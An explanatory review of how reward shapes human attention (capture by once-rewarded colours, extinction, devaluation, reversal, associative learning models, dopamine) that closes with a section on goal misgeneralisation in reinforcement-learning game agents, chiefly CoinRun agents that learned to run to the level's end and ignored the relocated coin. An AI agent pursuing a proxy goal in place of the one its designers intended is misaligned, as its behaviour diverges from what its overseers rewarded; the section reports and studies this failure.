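Telling people that a colour matters gives them knowledge and also makes them attend to the colour. In September 2026, Garre-Frutos and colleagues reported an experiment designed to separate these effects. Nobody received an explanation of the rewards. After a few of the search trials (12 to 24 out of 288), a letter R appeared, and one group had to report the colour of the distractor they had just seen, while the other had to report which side of the screen it had been on. Both groups had a reason to attend to the distractor, but only the first group had a reason to attend to its colour.

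The analysis included 153 people. In the group that reported colours, the high-value distractor slowed responses by 10.4 ms more than the low-value one (interval 4.0 to 16.8). In the group that reported locations, the difference was 1.2 ms (−5.3 to 7.6), with no sign that it grew during the session. Correct reports earned the same amount whichever colour they concerned, so the reporting task gave people no reason to favour the high-value colour.

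Attending to the colour strengthened capture, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew which colour went with bonus trials. People who knew the rule better also showed more capture. After the researchers adjusted for this knowledge, estimated capture was 7.2 ms in the colour group and −0.9 ms in the location group.

The evidence for a difference between the groups is modest. The team had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and obtained p = 0.025. With a two-sided test, this result would have been right at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the adjusted comparison (one-sided p = 0.037) would have missed it. But the pattern agrees with the laboratory's earlier results. When the researchers pooled those results, capture averaged about 12 ms where instructions or the reporting task had directed people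 to the colour, compared with about 2 ms where neither had.

This may explain why people in other experiments seemed to learn without knowing the rule. In the 2011 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people had to search for the rewarded colours, so they attended to them whether or not they noticed which paid more. In Bucker and Theeuwes's second experiment, the coloured shape was the only thing in the middle of the screen apart from the cross. Their first experiment fits this explanation less well, because the colours appeared off to the side and people could ignore them. Garre-Frutos and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which people learned an attentional bias even though careful tests classed them as unaware, or even though the reward appeared too faintly or briefly to perceive.

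Calling capture "automatic" therefore combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, automatic expression, is that a colour with an established value can draw the eyes against a person's interests and intentions. The work of Le Pelley, Watson and their colleagues supports this claim, although effort and advance information weaken the colour's pull. The second, automatic acquisition, is that the colour gains this pull whether or not the person attends to it or knows what it predicts. Bucker and Theeuwes showed only that the colour can gain its pull without people having to earn the reward by responding. The experiments by Failing and Theeuwes and the 2025 work by Garre-Frutos and colleagues count against fully automatic acquisition, at least when the colour is irrelevant to the task. The 2026 follow-up suggests that attention to the colour and knowledge of the rule each contribute.

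## What makes the bias fade or change: extinction, devaluation and reversal

Once a colour attracts attention because of past rewards, its value can change in three ways. In extinction, the reward stops. In devaluation, the colour still signals the same outcome but the outcome is worth less, as when someone who has just eaten sees the sign of a favourite restaurant. In reversal, the pairings switch, so the colour that used to signal a large reward now signals a small one or none.

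How the bias responds should depend on what people learned in the first place. They may have learned an expectation, in which the colour calls up an outcome and attracts attention according to what that outcome is worth now. The pull of a colour $c$ would then be something like

$$\text{pull}(c)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid c)\,V(o),$$

where $P(o\mid c)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after that colour and $V(o)$ is the outcome's current worth. Or they may have learned a habit, a tendency to look at the colour that past rewards built up and that no longer depends on $V$ at all.

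If the bias is purely an expectation of reward, it should disappear as soon as people know that the payments have ended. It should also adjust without further practice when the outcome's worth changes, and switch to the other colour once people have learned the new pairings. A pure habit should change only through repeated experience. Extinction and reversal are imperfect tests because both give people new experience with the colour, and enough of that would change a habit too. Devaluation is a better test because researchers can change what an outcome is worth while hiding which outcome people receive.

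### When the reward stops

Conditioned responses normally fade once the reward stops, but value-driven capture seemed to be an exception. In 2013, Anderson and Yantis reported that it could last up to nine months after training without further payment. Telling people that the rewards are over doesn't remove it immediately either. In *Attentional capture by Pavlovian reward-signalling distractors in visual search persists*, Watson, Pearson and colleagues (2019) added 48 unpaid trials to the end of Le Pelley's task and still found capture.

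The nine months away from the laboratory don't count as extinction, however, because although people must have seen many objects in the rewarded colours, they didn't see them in the task where those colours had been rewarded. The tests were also short. Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023), in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*, point out that earlier studies had shown the previously rewarded colour on only 60 to 120 test trials, whereas they showed it on 400 or 800.

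In each of the five experiments, people first learned to find rings of two colours. One colour usually paid 5 cents for a correct answer and the other never paid. A week later, they completed 1,600 unpaid trials. In the first experiment, 20 people kept searching for the same two colours. They were still faster at finding the colour that had paid in the last 100 trials, although its advantage had shrunk. The remaining advantage may not have been due to capture, because the task still required them to look for that colour.

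In the other four experiments, one of which they ran twice, Milner and colleagues put the old colours only on distractors. They found clear capture in just one experiment, with 35 people. Its target was the odd shape out, and half of the displays contained neither old colour. The colour that had earned payment slowed people by an estimated 16 ms compared with the unpaid one, but the difference shrank during the test and was no longer detectable in the last 100 trials. The unpaid colour, which people had also searched for earlier, didn't reliably slow them, which suggests that reward, and not just past searching, caused the distraction.

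The researchers found no reliable overall capture when people searched for new colours instead of an odd shape (three groups of 22, 19 and 19 people), or when 17 people searched for an odd shape in displays that always contained one of the old colours. They suggest that looking for particular colours protects people from distractions that could affect them if they were looking for whatever stands out. They add that rare distractors are harder to ignore than frequent ones.

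That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the pattern of positive and negative results suggests. In the four groups without reliable capture, the estimated slowdowns were 6, 12, 15 and 16 ms. Three of these are close to the 16 ms in the experiment that did find capture, which also had the largest sample. The researchers did not compare the arrangements directly, so small samples may explain much of the apparent difference.

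The evidence that the bias fades is stronger, though it may fade without people forgetting what was rewarded. In the odd-shape experiment with an old colour in every display, people tended at first to be slower with the previously rewarded colour than with the unrewarded one, but later became faster with it. If they had forgotten the colour's value, the difference should have shrunk to zero and stayed there. Milner and colleagues suggest that people learned to suppress the colour, in which case its old value might survive.

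### Rewards with and without penalties

Stopping all rewards also changes the purpose of the task, which might interfere with extinction. Garre-Frutos, Ariza and González (2025), in *The effect of reward and punishment on the extinction of attentional capture*, therefore let people keep earning points and removed only the bonus that one colour had signalled. They told people that this colour no longer meant extra points, then gave them another 288 trials, as many as in training.

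The task had two versions. In the first, 103 people lost points for wrong answers, and the high-value colour multiplied both gains and losses by ten. In the second, 111 people earned nothing for wrong answers. The table shows how much longer people took to respond with the high-value colour than with the low-value one.

| Stage | Errors lost points | Errors earned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training, average | 28 ms | 20 ms |
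| Last 48 trials of training | 35 ms | 25 ms |
| First 48 trials after the bonus ended | 24 ms | 18 ms |
| Last 48 trials after the bonus ended | 21 ms | 5 ms |

Telling people that the bonus had ended reduced the bias only modestly at first, if at all. The initial drop was barely significant in the version with penalties (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other. By the end, the bias was still strong in people who had faced penalties (95% confidence interval 12 to 31 ms) but no longer significant in the others (−3 to 13 ms). This final difference between the versions was significant, but a model of the whole phase did not show that the bias faded at different rates. The versions were also separate experiments, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to them.

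Attention alone may not explain the effect that persisted in the version with penalties. People lost a lot of points for a mistake on a bonus trial, so they had reason to slow down and check their answer whenever they saw the bonus colour. Garre-Frutos and colleagues suspect that this caution carried over after the bonus had ended. People were more accurate overall when they lost points for errors. During training, the high-value colour reduced accuracy only in the version without penalties, as one would expect if people facing penalties slowed down to avoid errors.

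Alternatively, the penalties may have made the outcomes more variable. Colours with variable outcomes also attract more attention, so the learning itself might have been harder to undo. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, but they are a reason to be wary of earlier evidence for persistence, because some of it came from tasks with penalties. In one such study, from the same laboratory, the bias lasted through an unpaid phase that was as long as the training.

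### When the outcome is worth less

In early devaluation studies, people learned that one picture often came before a chocolate smell or a drink, and later ate or drank until they no longer wanted the reward. Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024), in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, describe the results as mixed. One team found some evidence that the bias towards the picture had weakened, while another found that it persisted. But looking at the picture first did not put people at a disadvantage in those studies, because the target was as likely to be there as anywhere else, so they might have looked there simply because they liked the picture.

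Le and colleagues used the task in which looking at the coloured distractor cancels the reward, but each colour signalled a fruit that people could win, and each fruit was worth points. During the 384 training trials, blue might signal a lemon worth 500 points and orange a banana worth 10. The researchers could then change a fruit's value without changing which colour signalled it. People knew the value of each fruit from the start but had to learn from experience what the colours meant. As expected, they looked more often at the colour that signalled the 500-point fruit.

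The researchers then announced new values and asked questions to check that everyone had understood them. During the 192-trial test, some groups still saw which fruit they had won. The others learned only that they had won a fruit. They had no new experience of a colour leading to a particular fruit, so any change in their attention had to come from what they knew.

In the table, the first of the two values is for the fruit that was worth 500 points in training, and $d$ is the standardised difference in how often people looked at the two colours.

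| Fruit values in the test | Saw which fruit they won | People | Colour that drew more looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | No | 26 | Old high-value colour ($d=0.62$) |
| 10 and 10 | Yes | 25 | Old high-value colour ($d=0.95$) |
| 500 and 500 | No | 28 | Old high-value colour ($d=0.48$) |
| 500 and 500 | Yes | 27 | Old high-value colour ($d=0.46$) |
| 500 and 10 (unchanged) | No | 28 | Old high-value colour ($d=0.75$) |
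| 10 and 500 (switched) | No | 29 | No significant difference |
| 10 and 500 (switched) | Yes | 29 | New high-value colour ($d=0.38$, p = 0.051) |

The bias persisted when both fruits became equally valuable. It made no difference whether both were now worth a little or a lot, or whether people saw what they won. Across these 106 people, the bias was not significantly weaker in the test than in training, and it was also present in the fastest third of their first eye movements.

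Everyone could still state the new values at the end, and all but 12 people knew which colour went with which fruit. Leaving those 12 out didn't change the findings. The remaining participants noticed one colour more than the other despite knowing that the two were worth the same, so the extra attention did not reflect a higher current value.

The bias did change when the fruits exchanged values. People who knew about the switch but didn't see which fruit they won no longer looked significantly more at the old high-value colour, but they didn't come to prefer the new one either. A Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no preference for the new colour by about ten to one. People who also saw which fruit they won did start looking more at the newly valuable colour. This preference narrowly missed significance overall, but it was significant in their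 fastest eye movements (p = 0.017) and when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the colours (p = 0.036). Most of the change happened within the first 24 trials.

Le and colleagues explain the contrast by motivation. Changing an established attentional setting takes effort, and people have little reason to make that effort when both fruits are worth the same. After a switch, one fruit is again worth far more than the other, so updating is worth the effort. They note that such biases also seem to depend on relative, not absolute, value when they first form.

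It is odd to explain this change in attention as an effort to earn more points, because the change made points harder to earn. Looking at either colour cancelled the reward, so the best strategy in every version was to look at neither. People who kept the old bias risked losing only 10 points when they looked at the colour they favoured, whereas people who updated their attention risked losing 500.

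Perhaps people update because a new difference in value changes which stimuli their attention prioritises, whether or not the change helps them. Neither version of the idea has been tested directly, because the researchers proposed the role of motivation after the first results and did not measure effort. The samples were also small, and the difference between people who only knew about the switch and people whose values stayed the same narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

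### When the colours switch places

Reversal can show whether involuntary attention keeps up with what people deliberately look for. Liao and Anderson (2020), in *Inertia in value-driven attention*, tracked the eyes of 32 people as they searched for coloured squares. Looking at one colour earned 6.8 cents on average, another earned 3.2 cents, and a third earned nothing. After 192 training trials, people did the usual unpaid search for an odd shape. They then searched for the coloured squares again, with the rewards for the highest-paying and unpaid colours swapped, before doing a second unpaid shape search. People knew some colours would be worth more than others, but nobody told them which or warned them about the switch.

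People adapted to the switch while they were earning. They found the old and new high-value colours about equally fast in the first half of the new training, but were significantly faster with the new one in the second half. If later distraction simply reflected what people had most recently been keen to find, the new colour should have distracted them more than the old one in the shape search.

In the first 96 trials of the second shape search, people were slower to reach the target when the old high-value colour was present than with the other two colours. In the next 96 trials, there were no significant differences between the colours. Liao and Anderson conclude that people's deliberate priorities adjust faster than their involuntary biases, so the two must update at least partly separately.

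One weakness is that the old colour had not significantly distracted people in the first shape search, when it should have had a clear advantage, so the bias that supposedly lagged behind had not been visible before the switch. Liao and Anderson suggest that the first training was too short, and that people may have fully understood the link between colour and money only when it changed. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data. They also compared the old colour with the average of the other two, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the old and new high-value colours would be.

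Other experiments have found that attention changes when rewards are reversed. Le and colleagues cite studies in which two distractors exchanged their rewards and people's attention changed accordingly. *Changes of Attention during Value-Based Reversal Learning Are Tracked by N2pc* used an electrical brain response, the N2pc, to measure attention. People whose N2pc adjusted most after feedback were the most efficient learners. These results don't necessarily conflict with a lag, because people were still learning from rewards while researchers measured their attention. Liao and Anderson found the lag in a separate task that paid nothing and made colour irrelevant.

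### When the bias outlasts its usefulness

The bias can't be purely a habit or purely an expectation if it is to fit all of this evidence. An expectation should have evened out when people learned that both fruits were worth the same, and a habit should not have weakened when people were only told that the values had switched. Knowledge seems to influence the bias, but less than experience does.

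The amount of experience needed is less clear. In the fruit experiment, people who were shown their winnings saw the old high-value colour 96 times after it had lost its advantage, and the bias remained. In the version of Garre-Frutos and colleagues' task without penalties, people saw it 120 times under similar conditions, and the bias faded. So an old bias doesn't always persist when the values are equal, although the motivation account might suggest that it would. In the fruit experiment, the link between colour and points was less direct, which may have slowed the change, and with 25 people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual decline.

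The bias is most likely to persist when people rarely encounter the old cue without its reward, or when no other cue has become more valuable. It can also guide a free choice between equally good options. *The Attention Habit II* describes an experiment where people searched for a hidden target in a balanced display and could start wherever they liked. Their first eye movement tended to go in the direction that had earned more in an earlier task. Penalties also seem to make the slowing of responses last longer, though perhaps by making people cautious.

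The bias is most likely to fade when people see the cue hundreds of times without its reward, or repeatedly see a different cue bring the larger reward. Looking for a specific feature rather than anything unusual may also help, but the evidence is weaker. Knowing that a cue has lost its value is seldom enough to remove the bias immediately.

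## How reward teaches attention and attention limits learning

An old cue may keep attracting attention partly because people learn most about the things they attend to, and what they learn then changes where they attend. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) argued that this loop solves the curse of dimensionality, in which reinforcement learning becomes very inefficient as the number of relevant-looking features grows. They proposed that the brain learns only about the dimensions that predict reward. A dimension is a type of feature, such as colour, which includes the features red and green.

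### Finding out which feature pays

Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, studied both how reward teaches attention and how attention limits learning, using a game called the Dimensions Task. On each trial, 25 people in a brain scanner saw three columns, each containing a famous face, a famous landmark and a tool, and had 1.5 seconds to choose one. In each game, only one feature, the target, affected the chance of reward. If the target was the wrench, choosing the column with the wrench was rewarded with a probability of 0.75, and choosing either of the others with a probability of 0.25. After 25 trials, the researchers announced a new game but didn't reveal its target. The task was hard, and people chose the target on all of the last five trials in slightly under half of the games.

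Attention helps because the features can combine into 27 different columns, but someone who attends only to tools has just three things to learn about. In the researchers' model, each feature has a learned value $v_d$, where $d$ is its dimension, and each dimension gets a share of attention $\phi_d$, with the three shares adding up to 1. The value of a column is the weighted sum

$$V=\sum_d \phi_d\,v_d .$$

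After the choice, the difference between the reward $r$ and the value of the chosen column gives a prediction error, $\delta=r-V$. The model then updates each feature in that column in proportion to the attention its dimension received:

$$v_d \leftarrow v_d+\eta\,\phi_d\,\delta ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed of learning.

Suppose a person chooses a column with the wrench and earns a point ($r=1$), and let $\eta$ be 0.5. With the invented attention shares and old values in the table, the column was worth $0.6\times0.6+0.2\times0.2+0.2\times0.1=0.42$, so the prediction error is 0.58. With equal attention, the column would have been worth 0.30 and the error would be 0.70. The last column of the table shows the updated values under equal attention.

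| Feature | Attention | Old value | New value | New value with equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrench | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.774 | 0.717 |
| Face | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.317 |
| Landmark | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.217 |

Attention to tools gives the wrench more weight in the choice and most of the credit for the reward. The face and landmark that happened to appear with it get less credit than they would have if attention had been equal.

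The model represents noticing ($\phi$) and valuing ($v$) separately, so either can change without the other. They are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because a person who chooses the wrench may be attending to tools or may value the wrench highly. *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* reports a version of this problem. Its model's estimates of each person's learning rates and feature weights were correlated, and only their product captured how much rewards changed people's choices. The same difficulty arises when fitting a value model to an artificial agent's choices in a maze.

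Leong and colleagues therefore measured attention separately. They recorded how long people looked at each dimension and trained a classifier to recognise from brain activity whether a person was attending to faces, landmarks or tools. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.34), so the researchers combined them. They compared four versions of the model, in which attention influenced choices, learning, both or neither. The version with both predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 people. It also did best in games that people had failed to learn, so the result didn't depend on people who had already found the target and were simply looking at it.

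This is good evidence that the measured attention carries information about learning, but weaker evidence that attention causes the learning, because nobody manipulated it. A person who suspected that the wrench led to reward would look at the tools, choose the wrench and credit it with any reward. *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* used a later, similar task in which people built their own pictures from colours, shapes and textures. It concluded that people use both value learning and hypothesis testing. Some of what looks like attention-weighted learning may therefore be deliberate guessing.

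### What moves attention during the game

Learning also changed attention. The dimension that received the most attention contained the feature with the highest learned value on 61% of trials, and on 72% of the trials where attention was most concentrated. People switched to another dimension on about a third of trials. They were more likely to switch after an unrewarded trial, and the effect was still present four trials later.

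Reward seems to influence what people attend to beyond the effect of their past choices. In *Reward-sensitive attention dynamics during human reinforcement learning*, Radulescu, Leong and Niv compared three explanations. Attention might follow the features people have been choosing, the features that have recently come with a reward, or learned values, which also fall when a reward fails to arrive. Learned value predicted gaze better than recent rewards did, both overall and for 17 of the 25 people. The two predicted the brain measure about equally well, but learned value still did better than choice history.

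An April 2026 preprint, *Modulation of feature attention by reward prediction error explains value learning behavior*, concludes that value learning is best explained by limited attention that inverts its focus after a disappointing outcome. Such a learner is somewhat less precise in the long run but adapts quickly when the world changes.

None of this is value-driven capture, because people in the Dimensions Task had good reason to look at the feature that seemed to predict reward, and they looked elsewhere when it stopped doing so. The task shows how reward can direct attention when attending to the rewarded feature serves the person's goal. Whether a bias persists afterwards is a separate question, and explaining one requires knowing what learning changes.

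### Learning when salience stays fixed

The simplest answer comes from a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call it the most influential theory of how animals learn that one event signals another. On each trial, the strength $V_A$ of the link between cue A and an outcome changes by

$$\Delta V_A=\alpha_A\beta\,(\lambda-V_T).$$

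Here $\alpha_A$ is the salience of the cue, $\beta$ depends on the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. $V_T$ is the combined strength of all the cues present, so cues compete to explain the same outcome. The Dimensions Task model is a version of this rule with measured attention in place of fixed salience.

Blocking follows from this learning rule. Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after cue A, then presented A together with a new cue B before the same shock. The rats learned very little about B. Suppose $\alpha\beta$ is 0.2 for both cues, $\lambda$ is 1 and earlier training has raised A's associative strength to 0.95. On the first trial with both cues, B gains $0.2\times(1-0.95)=0.01$. If A had also been new, B would have gained 0.2. B is equally noticeable in both cases, but it gains less in the first because A already predicts the shock and leaves almost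 no error to learn from.

In overshadowing, neither cue has a head start but one is more salient. Let $\alpha\beta$ be 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Since both learn from the same error, A always gains four times as much as B, and the strengths approach

$$V_A=\lambda\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A+\alpha_B}=0.8,\qquad V_B=\lambda\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_A+\alpha_B}=0.2 .$$

On its own, B would eventually have reached 1. *Attention and associative learning in humans* (Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Denton and Kruschke that found this effect in people learning the correct response to patterns of coloured dots. When a sparse green pattern had always appeared with a dense red one, people later responded correctly to the green pattern alone only 38% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. When its partner had been equally sparse, they did so 82% of the time.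 Machine-learning researchers describe a related competition between features in neural networks, which they call gradient starvation.

On the first trial, $V_T$ is zero, so the rule predicts that a cue will gain as much associative strength alongside other cues as it would alone. But Mackintosh found overshadowing after a single trial. This result matters for attention because it suggests that cues can compete for something other than a shared error.

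### Learning that changes salience

In 1975, Nick Mackintosh proposed that $\alpha$ itself changes with experience. Animals come to attend more to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to one that predicts it no better or worse. Each cue also learns from its own error, $\lambda-V_A$, and not from a shared one. Mackintosh did not fully specify how attention changes, but Navarro, in *MAC1975*, gives a version that Le Pelley and colleagues used. For a single outcome it reduces to

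$$\Delta\alpha_A=\theta\left(|\lambda-V_X|-|\lambda-V_A|\right),$$

where $V_X$ is the combined strength of the other cues and $\theta$ sets how quickly attention changes. If A has a strength of 0.9, B has 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the bracket is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ for A and $-0.8$ for B. With $\theta=0.1$, A's salience rises by 0.08 and B's falls by the same amount.

This gives a different explanation of blocking. In Rescorla and Wagner's theory, the rat already expects the shock and so learns nothing from it, whereas in Mackintosh's, the rat stops attending to B. Pearce and Hall (1980), crediting Dickinson and Mackintosh, describe this as a contrast between an ineffective outcome and an ineffective cue. Pearce and Bouton cite experiments in favour of each explanation and think that blocking probably has several causes. Finding blocking in an animal or a machine therefore doesn't show whether attention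 has changed.

### Why persistence is not enough

Persistence doesn't reveal it either. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue with strength $V_0$ that appears alone and unrewarded $n$ times keeps a strength of

$$V_n=V_0\,(1-\alpha\beta)^n .$$

If $\alpha\beta$ is 0.02, a cue keeps 38% of its earlier strength after 48 unrewarded trials. If the cue doesn't appear, its strength doesn't fade. An agent that learned this way could keep choosing a cue long after the choice stopped being rewarded, even though the cue's salience never changed.

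Human capture experiments offer stronger evidence than persistence alone, because the previously rewarded colour drew people's attention even when they were looking for a shape. But the colour's learned value might have faded slowly and drawn attention anew on each trial, without any lasting change in how readily people process the colour.

One way to find out is to measure how fast people learn something new about the old cue. Suppose two cues have appeared equally often but only the first came with reward, and each is now paired separately with a new outcome, such as a sound. If $\alpha\beta$ is 0.2 for both, each cue's link to the new outcome will reach a strength of 0.67 after five pairings, whatever the first cue's past value. If the rewards had raised the first cue's $\alpha\beta$ to 0.3, its link would reach 0.83.

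A test of whether people have learned to ignore a cue needs a new outcome, because what they learned about the cue and the old outcome can distort the comparison. In one study that Le Pelley and colleagues discuss, people tried to predict whether a rabbit would appear under a magician's hat. At first a balloon was red or green at random, but later its colour predicted the rabbit. People who had seen the random balloons were slower to notice the connection than people who hadn't. They may have learned to ignore the colour, but they had also seen red balloons without a rabbit, so the connection was weaker in their experience.

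Le Pelley and McLaren avoided this problem in 2003. People learned which foods gave a fictitious Mr X an allergic reaction. Apples, for instance, reliably predicted either sweating or dizziness, while bananas predicted neither. Then a fictitious Mr Y ate the same foods and had nausea or itching. Apples and bananas now appeared together and predicted the new reactions equally well, but people learned more about apples. A later eye-tracking study found that people also kept looking longer at the foods that had been informative earlier.

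A stricter test replaces the cues. In a 1966 experiment by Eimas, children looked for a winning chip behind one of two coloured shapes. Colour showed where the chip was for some children, and shape did for others. All of them then learned a second game with new colours and new shapes, in which colour was what mattered. Those who had relied on colour before learned faster, although they could not have already assigned any value to the new colours. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* describes simulated learners that tracked only the values of features, without attention. They made the same errors whether or not the relevant dimension changed, but many people found the change of dimension much harder.

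Results like these are strong evidence that learning changes attention as well as value. They don't show that the change is involuntary, because people might reasonably expect apples to matter again. When Mitchell and colleagues told people that the informative foods were unlikely to matter in the next stage, the instruction altered the effect. Le Pelley and colleagues conclude from the wider evidence that both deliberate and automatic attention contribute.

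Being informative is also different from being rewarding. Apples and bananas differed in how well they predicted the reactions, but not in how good the outcome was. Le Pelley and colleagues find that people attend most to cues that reliably predict valuable outcomes. To attribute such a bias to reward, however, an experiment must vary the reward while keeping the cues equally informative.

Training with a cue can also slow later learning about it. Hall and Pearce followed a cue with a weak shock 60 times and then with a stronger one. The animals learned about the stronger shock more slowly than animals for which the cue was new, although Mackintosh's theory implies the opposite. Pearce and Hall proposed that animals attend to cues whose consequences still surprise them and stop learning about those they have mastered. Le Pelley and colleagues find much less support for this in humans. Still,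 slow new learning about an old cue would not prove that reward had left attention unchanged.

### Dopamine and the pull of a cue

The brain has something like the prediction error in these models. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when a reward is better than expected, and many researchers think this response drives learning. According to the theory of incentive salience, dopamine also makes a cue paired with reward "wanted", meaning that the cue attracts an animal in its own right, even if the animal enjoys the reward no more than before.

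When a lever slides into their cage shortly before food arrives in a tray, some rats approach the lever and gnaw it, although this does nothing to bring the food. Psychologists call this sign-tracking. Other rats go straight to the tray, so they have evidently learned what the lever predicts without finding it so attractive. Watson and colleagues suggest that attentional capture by signals of reward may be a human counterpart of sign-tracking. The comparison is useful because it separates knowing what a cue predicts from being drawn to it, but glancing at a coloured circle is very different behaviour from gnawing a lever.

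Anderson's *The attention habit* supports the link between attention and incentive salience with an experiment in which people stopped attending to the signals of a food reward once the food had lost its value. The fruit experiment by Le and colleagues weakens that argument, because people kept looking at the old high-value colour even when both fruits had become equally valuable.

Anderson also describes a study by Sali and colleagues in which people earned money for finding coloured targets. The colours later distracted people only if colour had predicted the size of each payment, and not if the payments had been fixed or random. Blocking may explain this, because if every colour pays the same on average, the task itself already predicts the reward and the particular colour adds no information.

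*Neurobiology of value-driven attention* (Anderson, 2019) combines the brain evidence into one account. When a reward exceeds expectations, dopamine signals strengthen the visual response to the cue that preceded it. After enough repetitions, the cue produces a stronger response in visual cortex, which feeds into a map of priorities in the parietal cortex. There the cue competes with the person's goals, much as if it had become brighter. A second route runs through the tail of the caudate, a deep brain structure that stores long-standing values of objects, to a centre that controls reflexive eye movements. This route bypasses the competition with goals, which might explain why people sometimes look at a cue against their own interests.

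Some of the evidence is causal, such as the finding that stimulating the caudate tail in monkeys biases their eye movements. The evidence about dopamine in people is mostly correlational. In one brain-imaging study, people who released more dopamine when rewarded in training were more distracted afterwards. In another, distraction correlated with the dopamine released in response to the distractors. People who release more dopamine may also differ in other ways that make them distractible.

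The main objection is that the mechanism may not be specific to reward. Cues that signal electric shocks or the loss of money also capture attention, and so, under some conditions, do targets that people have merely searched for many times. Anderson acknowledges that researchers have not directly compared these effects in the brain. Some findings suggest that they differ. Symptoms of depression are associated with weaker capture by rewarded cues but not by former targets, and activity in the dopamine centres of the midbrain predicted capture by cues for gains but not for losses. Without a direct comparison, the evidence also fits a more general process that prioritises any cue with important consequences, good or bad.

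## Game agents that reached the wrong goal: CoinRun and the coloured mazes

In most of the human experiments, one colour paid more than another, and researchers tested whether the higher-paying colour later attracted more attention. In the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, two features of a game always accompany the reward during training, so neither is linked to more reward than the other. The researchers then separate the features and see which one the agent follows.

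Langosco and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents and reported the results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 version added further tests and adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation".

### Running past the coin

CoinRun comes from Procgen, a collection of video games that generate new levels automatically. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. Nothing else earns a reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

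Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorise a sequence of moves and then fail on new ones, but with this much variety, the agent learned to handle unfamiliar levels. When they put the coin in random but reachable places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It generally ignored the coin, although it sometimes ran into it by accident.

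The agent collects the coin by accident often enough to make its score misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that ignored the screen and switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may have arisen because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

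Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to test whether it affected the agents' behaviour. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, which is good evidence that they weren't aiming for it.

A small change to training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place on 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As that share rose, agents less often reached the end without the coin, which the study counted separately from dying or getting stuck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe even 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues instead placed coins throughout the last fifth of each training level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in a level, even in places where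 they had never seen one.

### Why reward could not decide between the coin and the wall

In the standard game, an agent that reached the end of a level also reached the coin and got the reward. The coin and the end of the level therefore had the same reward history, so reward history alone can't explain why the agent later went to one and not the other.

When two cues always appear together, Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule gives the more salient one most of the associative strength, even though reward followed both equally often. This is called overshadowing. Something other than reward must also determine which of two equally rewarded features a deep network uses. Deep networks are far more complicated, though, and many things besides salience can make a feature easier for them to use.

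Reward history could still have amplified a preference that began for another reason. Once a network relies slightly more on the wall than on the coin, further rewards may strengthen that reliance. So the argument from equal histories rules out reward history as the reason for the initial difference, but not reward-shaped salience later in training.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned "move right" because it is the simpler rule. An agent can follow it without recognising anything in particular on the screen, whereas "go to the coin" requires it to find the coin. If the agent did learn this rule, it did so even though its reward history should have favoured the coin, since touching the coin always brought a reward and moving right often led to a monster.

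The 2022 experiments support the idea that the agent had learned to move right. Its training method, proximal policy optimisation, gives one network two outputs, called the actor and the critic. Only the actor chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and during training these estimates help to show whether a move turned out better than expected.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. But the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

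The actor and the critic learned from the same rewards and shared the same image-processing layers, but the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to expect reward at the wall. Reward history does not easily explain this difference. If we take the critic's estimate as a measure of what the agent values, the difference also shows that an agent can pursue something other than what it values.

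The agent may have barely processed the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also studied CoinRun agents and concluded that their internal state did not seem to represent the coin. Langosco and colleagues' saliency maps are less clear. The maps gave large weight to the end wall and occasionally to the coin, and the researchers caution that the coin might have had some influence on the critic. Still, the failure looks more like a failure to learn about the coin than like distraction by a once-rewarded cue.

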